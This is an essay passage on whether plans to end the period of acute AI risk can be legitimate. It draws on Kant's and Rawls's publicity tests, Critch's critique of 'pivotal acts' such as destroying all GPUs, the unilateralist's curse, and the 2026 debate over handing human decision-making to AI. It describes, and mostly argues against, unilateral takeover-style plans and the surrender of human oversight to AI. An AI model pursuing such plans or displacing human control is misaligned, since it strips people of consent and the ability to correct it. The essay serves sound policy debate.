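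The word "legitimate" is easy to misuse. When Critch wrote of "legitimate global regulatory efforts" in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), a commenter complained that the word blurs different objections. Someone who called a new COVID test illegitimate in 2020 might have meant that it didn't work, or only that regulators hadn't approved it. Critch agreed and used "a broader base of consensual actors" instead. Naming what is missing, such as consent, an explanation or a way to appeal, is usually clearer.

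### Kant and Rawls on publicity

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it cannot be made public. If someone has to hide a principle because announcing it would make everybody resist, he took this as a sign that the principle threatens everybody unjustly.

A company that planned to burn all GPUs would fail Kant's publicity test. Governments would probably shut it down if it announced the plan early, so it would have to keep the plan secret until nobody could stop it. A treaty, by contrast, needs publicity, because a secret promise to stop building dangerous AI reassures nobody. Kant thought that principles that need publicity to succeed agree with both justice and politics.

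The test still allows some secrets. Inspectors can't announce which data center they will visit next, but a government can publish the rule that lets them arrive without warning. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a principle is just because, as Kant pointed out, anyone with decisively superior power has no need to hide their intentions.

John Rawls made publicity part of his theory of justice. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that political power is legitimate when its holders use it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. This standard doesn't require citizens to endorse every regulation, such as rules on food labels. When they argue about the essentials, Rawls wanted them to rely on widely accepted facts and settled science rather than elaborate theories that experts still dispute.

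A plan to end the acute risk period would probably count as essential, since it could permanently settle who has power over whom. An AI's novel theory of world politics would be a poor basis for such a plan by Rawls's standard, even if true. But Rawls was writing about the citizens of one country, and the world has no constitution for everyone to endorse.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

The philosopher John Danaher applied similar ideas to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He worries about algocracy, or rule by algorithms, even when the algorithms decide well. The better they decide, the more reason officials have to defer to them, and the less citizens can take part in decisions or understand the reasons for those decisions. Societies could resist such systems, or accommodate them by finding ways for people to keep up, but Danaher doubts that either will work without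 sacrificing other things people value.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who exercise power with opaque systems owe the whole political community an explanation. It must allow reasonably competent members to determine that the powerful are following proper procedures and have the authority to act. That doesn't require everyone to trace every calculation, but Lazar thinks the explanation must also cover the computational tools. An official who could say only "the AI recommended it" would not have given one.

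### Whether an unexplained plan wrongs people

Suppose an AI's plan ends the acute risk period and nobody dies, but nobody can explain what it did or why the world now works as it does. One can argue that whoever approved the plan has still wronged everyone else by treating them much as a kind farmer treats livestock. People run their lives by weighing reasons, so anyone who settles their future owes them reasons they can weigh and, if necessary, reject. Nobody can give them those reasons if the plan can't be explained.

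The historian Yuval Noah Harari's biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

But a person can have a good reason to accept something without knowing how it works. Doctors used general anesthetics for generations without knowing how they produce unconsciousness, but they could tell a patient that many others had slept through operations and woken up. A plan that can be carried out only once has no such record. The only reason anyone could give for accepting it would be that the AI behind it was trustworthy, so people would need to understand the evidence for that instead.

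### Whether it provokes resistance

A plan that outsiders can understand also has a practical advantage, because rivals may be less likely to attack to stop it. A government that cannot understand what a rival is preparing has to guess its purpose. Suppose the government thinks there is a probability *p* that the plan is an attempt to seize power, which would do it harm *L*, and that stopping the plan now would do it harm *A*. It has reason to strike if *pL* > *A*. If striking would do it a tenth as much harm as losing power, it has reason to strike once *p* passes 10%. If suspicion alone puts *p* at 30%, an explanation that the government's own experts could confirm might lower it to 3%, well below that threshold.

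Explaining a plan doesn't always reassure people, though. A government that fully understood a plan to destroy its GPUs would have good reason to resist, so openness mainly protects plans that others could accept.

Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that planning a pivotal act causes harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to shut down its competitors by hacking, physical sabotage, media campaigns or threats has to hire people who will treat the rest of the world as opponents. Other institutions stop trusting the laboratory, and as it grows, its employees stop trusting one another. If the laboratory obtains a powerful technology, its employees will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. People who leave tell other companies about the plan, and those companies then fear for their safety and race harder. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal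 processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might walk out with a thumb drive and turn the AI on the company.

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that one careful developer isn't enough to prevent it, but argues that this doesn't mean the careful developer must attack the others. Before it has AGI, that developer will probably have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. Critch even thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to do it.

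A commenter replied that people who favor pivotal acts already expect this kind of persuasion to fail. The commenter argued that telling them it is the UN's job doesn't help if nobody can make the UN care, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This was a fair objection in 2022, but Critch's approach has had some success since then. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive spoke of slowing down, and members of Congress have since proposed a ban on superintelligence. Governments have not yet agreed to binding limits.

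Christiano warns that a laboratory with the power to impose one policy could impose any other. His warning applies even to a plan that everyone can read. Anyone can understand "Burn all GPUs", but outsiders couldn't be sure that the laboratory would stop there, because nobody could make it stop once it had won. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano adds that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond and "how toxic this kind of plan is".

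Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Some people want the more careful companies to build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this is functionally the same as a plan to dominate everyone else, because both start by assuming that "we are the good guys". Good intentions may well affect how a company uses its power, but outsiders can't easily check them.

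### Four hard cases

Most people couldn't explain how a vaccine trains the immune system or how higher interest rates reduce inflation, yet they generally accept both. They know roughly who decides, and independent experts can examine the evidence and object in public. Britain's government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter explaining why, and Parliament can change the Bank's powers. A policy can therefore be legitimate without everyone understanding it, but legitimacy does seem to require that some people outside the institution understand the policy well enough to object. There might be no such people for an AI's plan.

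In an emergency, firefighters can break down a door without first explaining why to the owner. The public gave them that power in advance and limited it, and someone can review their actions afterwards. AI may develop too fast for governments to explain their actions first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) warns that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to act. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects governments to create much of their AI policy "in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

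This is a much stronger reason for governments to decide now who may act in an emergency, and for how long, than for letting whoever has the strongest AI decide when one happens. A review afterwards is little use if the action can't be undone.

Suppose 80% of the world's adults vote for a plan after an honest debate, and it goes badly wrong. Its leaders still had a right to try it, just as a fairly elected government has a right to govern even if it wrecks the economy. But the vote wasn't evidence that the plan was safe. And if the plan could kill everyone, it also endangers those who voted against it and children who couldn't vote. A majority has a weaker claim to impose that danger on them than to raise their taxes.

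A plan the public can understand may still lack legitimacy if two great powers impose it. MIRI's draft agreement would begin with an executive council of the United States and China. People in Brazil or Nigeria could understand the rules and still have no say in them. Kant's remark about superior power applies to such a council, because two governments that nobody can resist have no need to hide their plans. The plan would have a better claim to legitimacy if other countries could join the council, propose changes and share the benefits.

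Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. In an example with invented values, a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a country, racing is worth 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. The country should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang think verification and a witness that every side finds credible could give countries that confidence. They argue that evaluators could not do so if the companies engage them and write the thresholds they apply.

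If a government values permanent dominance at more than 10, no witness will make it prefer the slowdown. An assembly also couldn't confirm that an AI's design was safe, though it could hear from experts who had tried. It would be better suited to deciding how much risk people are willing to take. Engineers may be able to estimate that a plan has a 15% chance of catastrophe, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to accept that chance for everyone else.

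### When survival is at stake

A defender of unilateral action can reply that people can't govern themselves if they are dead. A company that saves everyone without permission does far less harm than one that waits for permission and lets everyone die. This is right in the extreme case. Someone who was certain that humanity was about to die, and had a sure way to prevent it, should use it.

Nobody is likely to be in that position. The company would be acting on its own estimate of the danger, and outsiders might be unable to check either the estimate or the plan. Several companies could make the same argument, and some would be wrong. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they must act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Requiring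 a group to convince others first gives them a chance to find its mistake, which can help people survive.

Other considerations can still outweigh legitimacy. The case for acting without permission would be strong if the evidence of danger were public and overwhelming, governments had refused to act, and no authorized plan could work in time. But to establish that last condition, a company would have to show that the slower, authorized alternatives would fail, not just compare its own plan with doing nothing.

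### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, released a one-sentence statement that made public support a condition for building superintelligence. The signatories call for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories.

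In an American poll the institute also released, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95% could include people with no opinion.

Under the statement, scientists would judge whether superintelligence was safe, and the public would decide whether to have it, without needing to understand the technical case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That leaves out the condition of strong public buy-in, under which even a safe superintelligence would stay prohibited if people didn't want it. The statement doesn't define strong buy-in or specify whose is needed, and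 a majority of Americans would be only a small share of the people affected.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In October 2026, Ball gave a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will run companies and governments. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, and added, "I despise the silent consensus." He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

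A week later, Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People who hold this view compare it to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

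Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or more secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but held a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as designing a cancer drug. Earlier that month, Altman had used the phrase "terrible idea" about a gradual handover. Mills (2026) quotes Amodei in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* as complaining that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

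Some readers weren't convinced. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objected that AI companies are trying to replace people with machines and that "No one voted for this". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. But Mowshowitz thinks the executives who reject a handover have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is at least as bad as a handover.

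Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing works less well for a plan to end the acute risk period than for cancer drugs, because writing the plan is a task but carrying it out would mean governing everyone. If officials approved the plan without being able to check it, the AI would in effect have made the decision.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, as saying that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity plays in this. Alexander's condition requires someone to understand the evidence that the AI is aligned, but "our own" could mean a few hundred researchers or the whole world.

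### What people would need to understand

For most decisions, legitimacy doesn't require the public to understand the plan. People need to know who is deciding, what limits apply, roughly how much danger they face and how they can stop it. They also need independent experts who understand the plan well enough to warn them. A treaty that limits training runs could meet this standard even if few voters could say what a training run is. Plan A's rules on open research would also give outside experts something to examine.

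If nobody can stop a plan after it begins, people can refuse it only beforehand, so they need much better reasons to agree. This would be true of Yudkowsky's GPU-destroying machines and of the last step of Plan A, after which people could no longer shut the AIs down. The public wouldn't have to follow the mathematics of alignment to approve that last step legitimately, but it would need experts who could have said no to explain why those AIs deserved permanent trust.
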